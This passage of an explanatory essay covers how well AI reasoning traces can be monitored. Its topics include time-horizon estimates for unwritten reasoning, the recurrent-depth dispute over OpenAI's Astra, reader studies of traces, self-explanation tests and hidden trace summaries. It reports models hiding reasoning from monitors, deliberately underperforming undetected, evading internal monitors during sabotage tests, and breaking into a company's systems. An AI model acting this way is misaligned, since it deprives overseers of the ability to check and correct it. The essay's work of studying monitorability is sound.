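p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the main fit, h is 18.7 minutes and s is 0.554. These values imply success rates of 80% on 90-second tasks, 67% on five-minute tasks and 34% on one-hour tasks. At the horizon of about 19 minutes, the success rate is only 50%, which is far from reliable.

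The researchers guess that Astra's horizon is 15–40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, though the 95% interval ran from under one minute to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The figure for Astra depends on results that the researchers assumed. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, so the data barely showed where its performance drops off. The real short-answer results alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary task sets, lasting 2–96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every task in them. That lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. With only three imaginary sets, lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate was 43 minutes. Leaving out the sets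 on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes.

A commenter objected that the fitted curve did not itself predict these failures. The reply was that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would very likely fail tasks that take a person days. That is plausible, but the choice of ten sets is nearly arbitrary and strongly affects the result.

The raw scores don't depend on this assumption:

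| Task, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without error. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, since the researchers gave Astra a new one that was better at drawing out immediate answers.

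Contamination is another possible cause. The short-answer sets are public, so Astra's training data may have included some of the questions, and a memorized answer looks the same as one the network computed. This could inflate the scores on exam questions in particular.

When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 at the start of its trace on GPQA questions, its accuracy was near chance, and it improved as the model wrote more. Astra, a newer model, however, answers most questions of this kind correctly without writing anything down, so a trace it wrote for one of them might contribute very little.

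The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, also measures this ability. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in AISI's December figures, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra, also on mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. These figures roughly agree with the independent estimate, although the mix of tasks is different.

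AISI has also tested later models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for other properties that affect monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Extra tokens that carry no reasoning

The researchers who tested Astra also added meaningless text to the end of the questions, counting 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a chosen total, and again asked for an immediate answer. These tokens could not carry an intermediate result from the top of the network back to the bottom, because the researchers had written them in advance. Yet adding 500 of them raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%.

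The filler gave the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, without lengthening the longest possible chain of steps. Astra evidently used these extra positions. But ten filler tokens lowered its score on a set of numerical strategy questions by 14 points.

This complicates the picture of a trace as a scratch pad, because some of a trace's benefit could come from its length rather than its content. If the model wrote a page comparing the two bookkeepers, the page might improve the ranking partly by giving the network more room to compute, and nobody could read that extra computation in the text.

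### Recurrent depth in numbers

Recurrent depth increases the number of steps a network can take before it writes a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small open-weight model that uses its 22 layers twice, gets 44 layer applications per token without extra layer weights. The 23rd application reuses the weights of layer 1, the 24th reuses those of layer 2, and so on. In the lookup example, this would increase the longest chain within one pass from 22 steps to 44.

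Raschka describes a more extreme design from 2025, a model with 3.5 billion weights that has two opening layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two closing layers. Its developers varied the number of repeats at random during training. Whoever runs the model can then choose how many repeats to use, and software can also stop early for a token once another repeat hardly changes the prediction.

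| Model | Layers with their own weights | Passes through the repeated part | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| The 2025 model, 32 repeats | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| The 2025 model, 64 repeats | 8 | 64 | 260 |

More repeats helped the 2025 model on only some tasks. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, levelled off after about eight repeats, while school mathematics and programming benefited from more. Raschka also cites a study that tested memory and reasoning separately. Looping hardly changed how much information a network stored, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics.

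Published figures for how much computation looped models save differ widely. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that looped models have matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. Raschka points out that 44 layer applications take about as much computation as 44 separate layers, so the direct saving is in memory for the weights. He cites a September 2026 study in which looping cut training computation by an estimated 6.8–18%. These smaller figures are probably the better guide, because the study compared looped and ordinary models at equal computation per token.

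The 2025 looped model can still write a trace, so Kahn's statement that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer is wrong as a general description. Looping adds computation before each token without reducing the number of tokens the model can write. It also doesn't remove the limit on serial steps, so a network with 44 layer applications still has to write text to complete a chain of 45 steps.

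### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but made less of its reasoning visible. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the article's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, and the technique was recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in its activations, in a form people cannot read.

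The reaction was strong, partly because investigators had recently relied on traces to work out what happened when several OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI would be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

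Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He added that monitoring through traces was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture changes.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI has confirmed. Kahn states as fact that OpenAI used recurrent depth, and reports that its researchers said they had limited it to keep the trace legible. Hashim writes only that Pachocki did not deny it. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's article. OpenAI told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. Pachocki's statement does not establish whether OpenAI used recurrent depth because, as Raschka notes, it would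 also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. In some tests, recent models have also concealed their reasoning from monitors.

#### Is a factor of two small?

Much of the disagreement is about how deep a network must be before its unwritten reasoning becomes a concern. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that Pachocki's figure is reassuring, because a network of that depth still needs a written trace for complex tasks. The essay cites one proposal to call reasoning "neuralese" once it runs for 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable text. A single pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400, so a network of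 the same depth could loop 250 times before reaching that threshold.

Geoffrey Irving of AISI thinks such a threshold offers little protection, and he calls a depth limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He asked specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what networks of a given depth can compute. So far they have agreed that a depth limit restricts a computation significantly only if it is very low.

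The essay itself contains a figure that supports his concern. In experiments on open-weight models, its author and colleagues found that 1.3 times as many layers went with twice the time horizon. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

Six times GPT-5.5's horizon of 3 minutes is 18 minutes, close to the estimate for Astra. This match is not evidence that looping produced the gain, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5, better training also lengthens the horizon, and looping the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The author also warns that the experiments had several confounding factors. Still, the calculation shows that doubling a network's depth may greatly change what it can do before it writes.

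Several of the alarmed researchers were more worried about later models than about Astra. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could easily raise it. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra's trace was much harder to monitor, but he feared that OpenAI could increase the recurrence enormously if it took the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

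Published models give this fear mixed support. The 2025 model shows that a network can run with far more than two loops. But larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops, according to a literature summary in the same essay. An AI model wrote that summary, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers, so it is weak evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether more loops would improve a model of Astra's size.

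#### Shorter traces and greater ability

Raschka doubts that recurrent depth explains much. He thinks a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points to two earlier OpenAI models of the same generation. The smaller, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was much less interpretable. At equal accuracy, Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol. Raschka thinks the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported could also come from shorter traces, whatever the architecture.

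Raschka grants that more looping could move some computation out of the text and into the activations, but adds that a larger model would have the same effect. This is a good argument against blaming the loops, but it does not help anyone who relies on the trace. If a network compares two CVs correctly in a single pass, the reader has less to examine, whether the reason is looping, more layers or better training.

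The comparison with Sol also has a limitation, because token counts don't show whether a shorter trace leaves out only false starts or also steps that produced the answer. The tests without a trace at least show how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on those tests, so the possibility that its trace leaves out necessary steps deserves more weight than Raschka gives it.

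### What drives the trend

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning traces was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. First, reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training pressure can also reach the trace. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. Third, better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much more capable without any trace.

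OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), co-authored by Pachocki, examined these causes indirectly by measuring how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can follow instructions about what its trace should contain. The study calls the second measure controllability.

Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a written trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. The study calls its measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

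The perplexity result matters most for the argument about loops. Developers lower perplexity to make models better at nearly everything, so a company that rejected recurrent depth would still see unwritten reasoning improve, though architecture can speed this up. Both points are compatible with Pachocki's claim in September that the trend did not depend on architecture, but they leave open how much of Astra's jump came from lower perplexity and how much from architecture.

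The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning. Controllability dropped by more than a factor of ten in a small open-weight model that researchers trained on mathematics. The November finding that reinforcement learning can raise controllability may reflect different training tasks or more advanced models. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. The technology news site The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried" by the decline, since OpenAI's safety strategy relies on trace monitoring and has no good substitute for it.

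Pachocki hopes to combine trace monitoring with monitors that read a network's activations. Only the developer could run such monitors on a closed model.

A person might take five minutes to compare the two CVs. On the curve fitted to Astra's results, the model succeeds at about two-thirds of tasks of that length without writing anything. This figure is only a loose guide here because ranking applicants, unlike solving puzzles, has no single right answer. Still, the owner cannot assume that the model had to write out its comparison in the trace. METR's 2025 result may not hold for newer models, because they may be able to use some clues without the written steps that earlier models needed.

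## Studies of readers, and what users learn by questioning a model

An informative trace is useful only if people read it correctly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems. For each question, participants had to pick which of four sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of a marked later sentence. The researchers had found the answers by deleting each sentence before the marked one in turn and having the model continue.

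Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI.

One question shows why the task was so hard. A trace about a runner contained the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would look for the one that gave the distance. Without the "step by step" sentence, the model began planning its calculation instead of listing the facts. The distance was also in the original problem, so the model did not need the earlier sentence that gave it. The test therefore measures what influences the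 next sentence, which can differ from what supports the conclusion. It is still good evidence that people can't tell from the text how a model uses it.

Some traces are also unpleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of trace for questions about events that overlap in time. Training on R1's raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. But R1's traces got the lowest ratings from readers, with a separate group of 25 people rating each kind. Readers rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for R1's traces and 4.55 for summaries of the same traces. A third kind, generated by a program and correct by construction, got some of the highest ratings but was among the worst for training. The ratings reflect how clear a trace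 felt, and the researchers did not test what readers had understood.

### Do traces help people catch mistakes?

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared which formats people like with which ones help them evaluate a model's output. Its 50 participants saw GPT-5's solutions in six formats, and some of the solutions had one planted error. The table gives four of the formats.

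| Format | Chose it as the best overall | Saw an error in a correct trace | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. But each participant checked only one trace in each format, so every row is based on at most 50 readings. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could represent two false alarms in 26 readings and five in 24. The gap in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously.

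Whether readers notice an error also depends on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, along with its reasoning trace. Participants reported an error in 69% of traces that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that invented a detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of traces that had none. Omissions were also the most common fault in the models' unaltered reasoning. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, but did not change how much readers trusted the model.

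If the employment gap affected the ranking but the trace never mentions it, the trace has the kind of fault that the owner of the bookkeeping firm, like other readers, is least likely to notice.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

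| What the group saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the trace helped them a little. This result is milder than the study's conclusion that traces are persuasive without being informative and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

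Readers who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but this result is uncertain too. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points, as large as the improvement.

Participants were poor judges of the explanations' value. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the real trace in 56.5% of cases. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right about whether it was correct 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful.

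### Predicting the answer to a changed question

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict how the model would answer altered versions of the question. If a model says it ranked applicant B first because of B's certificate, and that explanation is accurate, a reader should be able to predict what happens when B has no certificate. The test works on closed models because it requires no access to the model's internals. Mayne and colleagues used language models as the predictors and found that explanations improved their predictions.

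People seem to gain much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

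Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but misled participants when a vivid detail suggested a rule the model did not apply. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would classify police officers as in danger.

Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models as predictors. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Studies that use models in place of readers may therefore greatly overstate how much explanations help people.

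An explanation doesn't have to be well written to be useful for prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared polished explanations with plain templates showing which sentence in the source text had most influenced the answer. The templates were substantially more helpful to a model that had to predict the next answer. The owner might therefore learn more from a short note that the line about the certificate mattered most than from a polished paragraph on professional standards.

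### Asking the model why

Researchers can also ask a model to propose a change to the input that would reverse its decision, then make that change and check whether the decision reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed at this more often. When prompted to base their edits on a stated rationale, the models made smaller edits that were closer to what people would have chosen but less likely to reverse the decision. According to the study, such edits are useful evidence about a model's behaviour but should not be read as direct access to its reasoning.

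Most of these tests use quiz questions or planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The function returned values from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which did not change what the program does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

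Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and tested whether a model could predict the effect of an edit without trying it. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and a proposed edit, sometimes with tools that read the target model's activations, including activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

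#### Training models to give better explanations

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use the prediction test as a training signal. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and collect the model's trace. A second model reads the trace and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, and training then favours traces that lead to correct predictions. The model can still follow the professor's opinion, as long as its trace states that influence.

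To score the result, they combine two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that flagged every answer would catch all the influenced ones but wrongly flag all the rest, so it would score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But when the altered questions were more varied, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points. The gains also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. The training seems to make models better at reporting a familiar kind of influence, much more than it improves their explanations in general.

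Hase and Potts found no advantage for larger models before this training, whereas *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that size mattered most. The two measured different skills. A large model may be good at finding an edit that reverses its decision but still omit the decisive fact from an ordinary trace.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on a narrower task, answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The skill carried over to kinds of prompt not used in training, including hint tests. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. The researchers also trained models to write full explanations. These helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific claims that were confident but wrong.

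A further problem is that training a model to describe itself may change the behaviour it describes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares a trained model's explanations with both the original model's behaviour and the trained model's current behaviour. It reports that the explanations tracked the changes in behaviour, although the training examples described only the original model. This is encouraging, because a model that had merely memorised the examples would describe the original model's behaviour instead.

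Training can also reduce the mismatch between a model's descriptions and its behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models for consistency across related answers, and distinguish adjusting a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from adjusting its behaviour to fit its descriptions. If a model's output includes the false claim that it ignores names when ranking applicants, the first approach would correct the claim and the second, which an employer would presumably prefer, would make it true.

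### Can a model report on its own activations?

A model can explain its own behaviour correctly without introspection. It might predict that behaviour from general knowledge of language models, as an outside observer would. To test for introspection, researchers change a model's activations in a known way and check whether its statements match the change.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", which the model completes with "France". The researchers replaced part of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, then trained models to predict the outcome. The answer changed in half of the examples, so a model that always predicted a change would be right only half the time, no better than chance.

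Untrained models mostly guessed. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects on its own activations better than other models did. This supports the idea that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage in predictions about edited prompts and did not find it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on data about itself and about the other, and each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two results are compatible, because a model could have some special access to the effects of a change in its activations without being able to use that access to explain a decision.

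Neither result gives much reason to trust ordinary self-reports. A chat model's statement that it "weighed experience most heavily" is a claim about its internal computation. Models without special training did no better than guessing on the one task here that tested such claims directly.

### Models that teach users about themselves

Kim and colleagues propose learning about a model by talking with it, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model keeps track of what the user knows and offers explanations of itself without being asked, which should improve the user's understanding of the model. For example, it might detect that the owner believes it ranks CVs by total years of experience, and offer a pair of CVs for which that belief gives the wrong prediction.

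Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program uses puzzles slightly beyond a player's current ability to teach the player an idea that no human has discovered. In another, researchers question a model while switching parts of its network on and off, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues prefer direct inspection for models that might be deceptive, but they suggest that long questioning could still expose contradictions, especially if researchers can compare the answers with changes inside the network. They also warn that a model's picture of its user could affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. The method is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of it and no two conversations are alike.

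In the studies of readers, people rated an argument written after the fact as more helpful than a real trace. A model that adapts its explanations to please a user could therefore easily make that user more confident without improving their understanding. Any test of this proposal should measure whether users predict the model better, rather than how satisfied they are.

### A check that any user can run

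The owner of the bookkeeping firm can test a model's explanation of its own answer using only a chat window. Suppose the owner asks why B came first and gets the reply that experience decided it, because eleven years made A overqualified. If that is true, A should come first more often when A is listed with less experience.

1. Write one prompt that asks only for the better applicant, and keep the wording and the order of the CVs fixed.
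2. Make a second version in which A has five years of experience instead of eleven. Adjust the dates of A's jobs, but keep the two-year gap and everything else.
3. Run each version 50 times. Start a new conversation each time, with any memory feature off, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. Count how often B comes first in each version, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

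If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n is the number of runs of each version, the interval is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The table shows invented results for this edit and two others. "B" always means the CV with five years of experience, whichever name is on it.

| Version | B came first | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 of 50 (82%) | | |
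| A has five years of experience | 24 of 50 (48%) | −34 | −51 to −17 |
| B has no certificate | 12 of 50 (24%) | −58 | −74 to −42 |
| The two names change places | 38 of 50 (76%) | −6 | −22 to +10 |

The first edit supports the model's reply, since its interval lies well below zero. The second shows that the reply was incomplete, because the certificate also had a large effect. The owner cannot conclude that the certificate matters more than experience in general, because there is no common scale for comparing six years of work with one certificate.

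The result for the names is inconclusive because it is consistent with both no effect and a drop of 20 points, which would be serious discrimination. The owner would need roughly 500 runs of each version to narrow the interval to about 5 points either way. That is tedious by hand but easy for someone who can write a short script and pay for API access.

The formula fails when every run gives the same result. If B came first in all 50 runs, it would give a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Du and colleagues use for their own repeated runs, gives a range of 93–100%.

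A good test also includes an edit that should make no difference, such as a new telephone number. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial rewording sometimes changes a model's output for no apparent reason, and they excluded such unstable cases from their main evaluation. If changing the telephone number moves the ranking by 20 points, a similar shift after any other edit is little evidence that the edit mattered. An owner who tries many edits should expect about one in twenty of those with no real effect to look significant by chance.

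Done carefully, the check shows that a particular change to the input affects the ranking of these two applicants, but not how. Shortening A's career also makes A look younger and probably cheaper to hire, and the network may have responded to either. If the ranking does not change, experience may still matter to the network. The certificate alone might be enough to put B first, even if experience would decide between two applicants without certificates.

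The owner could learn more about how the model treats experience in other applicants by running the original and edited versions of 50 different pairs of CVs. The result would still apply only to applicants like those in the sample, and only until the developer replaces the model.

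## Deployed products: what users are shown and what they are entitled to know

The owner of the bookkeeping firm can run the edit test on any chat product. Reading the trace behind the ranking is harder, because the developer decides how much of it to show. OpenAI has withheld most raw reasoning since September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. Anthropic and Google now withhold it too.

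### What the main products return

OpenAI tells developers who build on its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not show them the raw reasoning tokens. They can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Developers who don't request one get the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output even though developers cannot read them.

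According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace of a Claude model. Developers get a summary by default on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but on newer ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic recommends leaving the summary out of products that don't display it, because the answer then starts to appear sooner. The response also contains the full trace in encrypted form, which the developer cannot read. The developer's software sends it back in the next turn so that Claude can continue from it.

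Google also charges for a Gemini model's full reasoning but returns only a summary, and only when one is requested. Google Cloud's *Pensando*, the Portuguese version of a guide that covers Gemini 4, says that people who try models in Google's Agent Studio can inspect the whole thinking process. This claim is misleading, because the same page later says that the panel shows summarised steps.

Open-weight models are the exception. For companies that host its gpt-oss models, OpenAI recommends returning the raw trace unless the customer's request excludes it.

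| Model | What a developer gets by default | What a developer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Answer | Summary |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Answer | Summary |
| Gemini 4, through the API | Answer | Summary |
| gpt-oss, on a host that follows OpenAI's advice | Answer and full trace | Answer alone |

Developers control these settings. If the owner used a recruitment tool that another company had built on Claude, that company would decide whether to request the summary and whether to display it, so the owner might see only the ranking.

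### What a summary can leave out

Anthropic has a different model summarize the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summaries. Yet the sample summaries in the developers' guides are in the first person. In Google Cloud's example, a Gemini model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the summary includes the line "My gut tells me to try factoring". For the question "What is the capital of France?", OpenAI's sample pairs a plain one-sentence answer with a summary of more than 70 words, which includes a remark that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm.

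Readers will naturally take such lines for the model's own reasoning, as most participants in the study by Palod and colleagues did with another model's argument. Google encourages this reading by advising developers who get unexpected results to study the summaries to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion".

A summary omits whatever the trace omits, and the summariser may leave out more. In Young's experiments, about 70% of traces acknowledged the hint that had changed the answer. If a summariser kept a hypothetical 80% of those acknowledgements, only about 56% of the summaries would contain one. A summary may also leave out a change in the model's answer. If the model ranked applicant A first for half a page of its trace, then switched to B after rechecking the certificate, a summary that gave only the case for B would not show that the decision was close.

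Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this because they see only the summary and not the full reasoning. Researchers can summarise reasoning traces from open-weight models themselves, but the reader studies that did this measured how clear people found the summaries and whether they accepted the answers. They did not measure how often a summary omits the fact that decided the answer, and there is little published evidence on that.

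The owner cannot get around the summary by asking the model to copy its trace into the reply. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic may refuse a request meant to extract the internal reasoning, labeling the refusal "reasoning extraction". The owner can still ask why B came first, but the reply will be a new explanation rather than a record of the original reasoning.

### Why developers withhold the trace

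When OpenAI announced o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning as reasons for not showing users the raw chain of thought.

Competition is the easiest reason for hiding traces to understand, because rivals can use them for distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output. OpenAI now describes some of its restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning as safeguards against distillation. Anthropic says more vaguely that summaries prevent misuse. The protection is imperfect, since *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning could be recovered from several services.

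The monitoring argument for hiding traces starts from the danger Korbak and colleagues described, that training a model to write inoffensive traces makes them less informative. Without that training, a trace may contain offensive or dangerous text that the company does not want to show customers. OpenAI chose to hide the traces rather than train them to be inoffensive. If OpenAI is right, customers who demanded to see every trace might end up with less informative ones.

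This argument works only if the developer leaves the trace alone, and customers can't confirm that. It also doesn't explain why customers who accept the risk of unpleasant text shouldn't have the option to see the trace.

### System cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, a document that describes its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran before release. System cards are the main public source on how well a closed model's reasoning can be monitored. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, in these cards and in published research, against five indicators:

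- Access: whether qualified outsiders can read raw traces and learn the relevant facts about the model's architecture.
- Naturalness: how easily a person can follow the trace, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- Faithfulness: results from several tests, because no single test catches every way a trace can mislead.
- Detection: the share of harmful actions that a monitor misses.
- Uplift: how much better a monitor does when it can read the trace as well as the model's actions.

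All three developers got full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. The marks are for disclosure, so a developer can earn full marks by reporting a bad result. The developers use different tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare even where all three report them.

Davies and Bearman found no developer with a comprehensive set of tests for faithfulness. Anthropic's recent cards include a score for unfaithful thinking, and the company keeps finding some, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's card for Astra suggests that the model's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but doesn't regularly report it with its models.

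Developers do publish unwelcome findings. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. It also reports that the model could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that the model's traces are still legible and informative.

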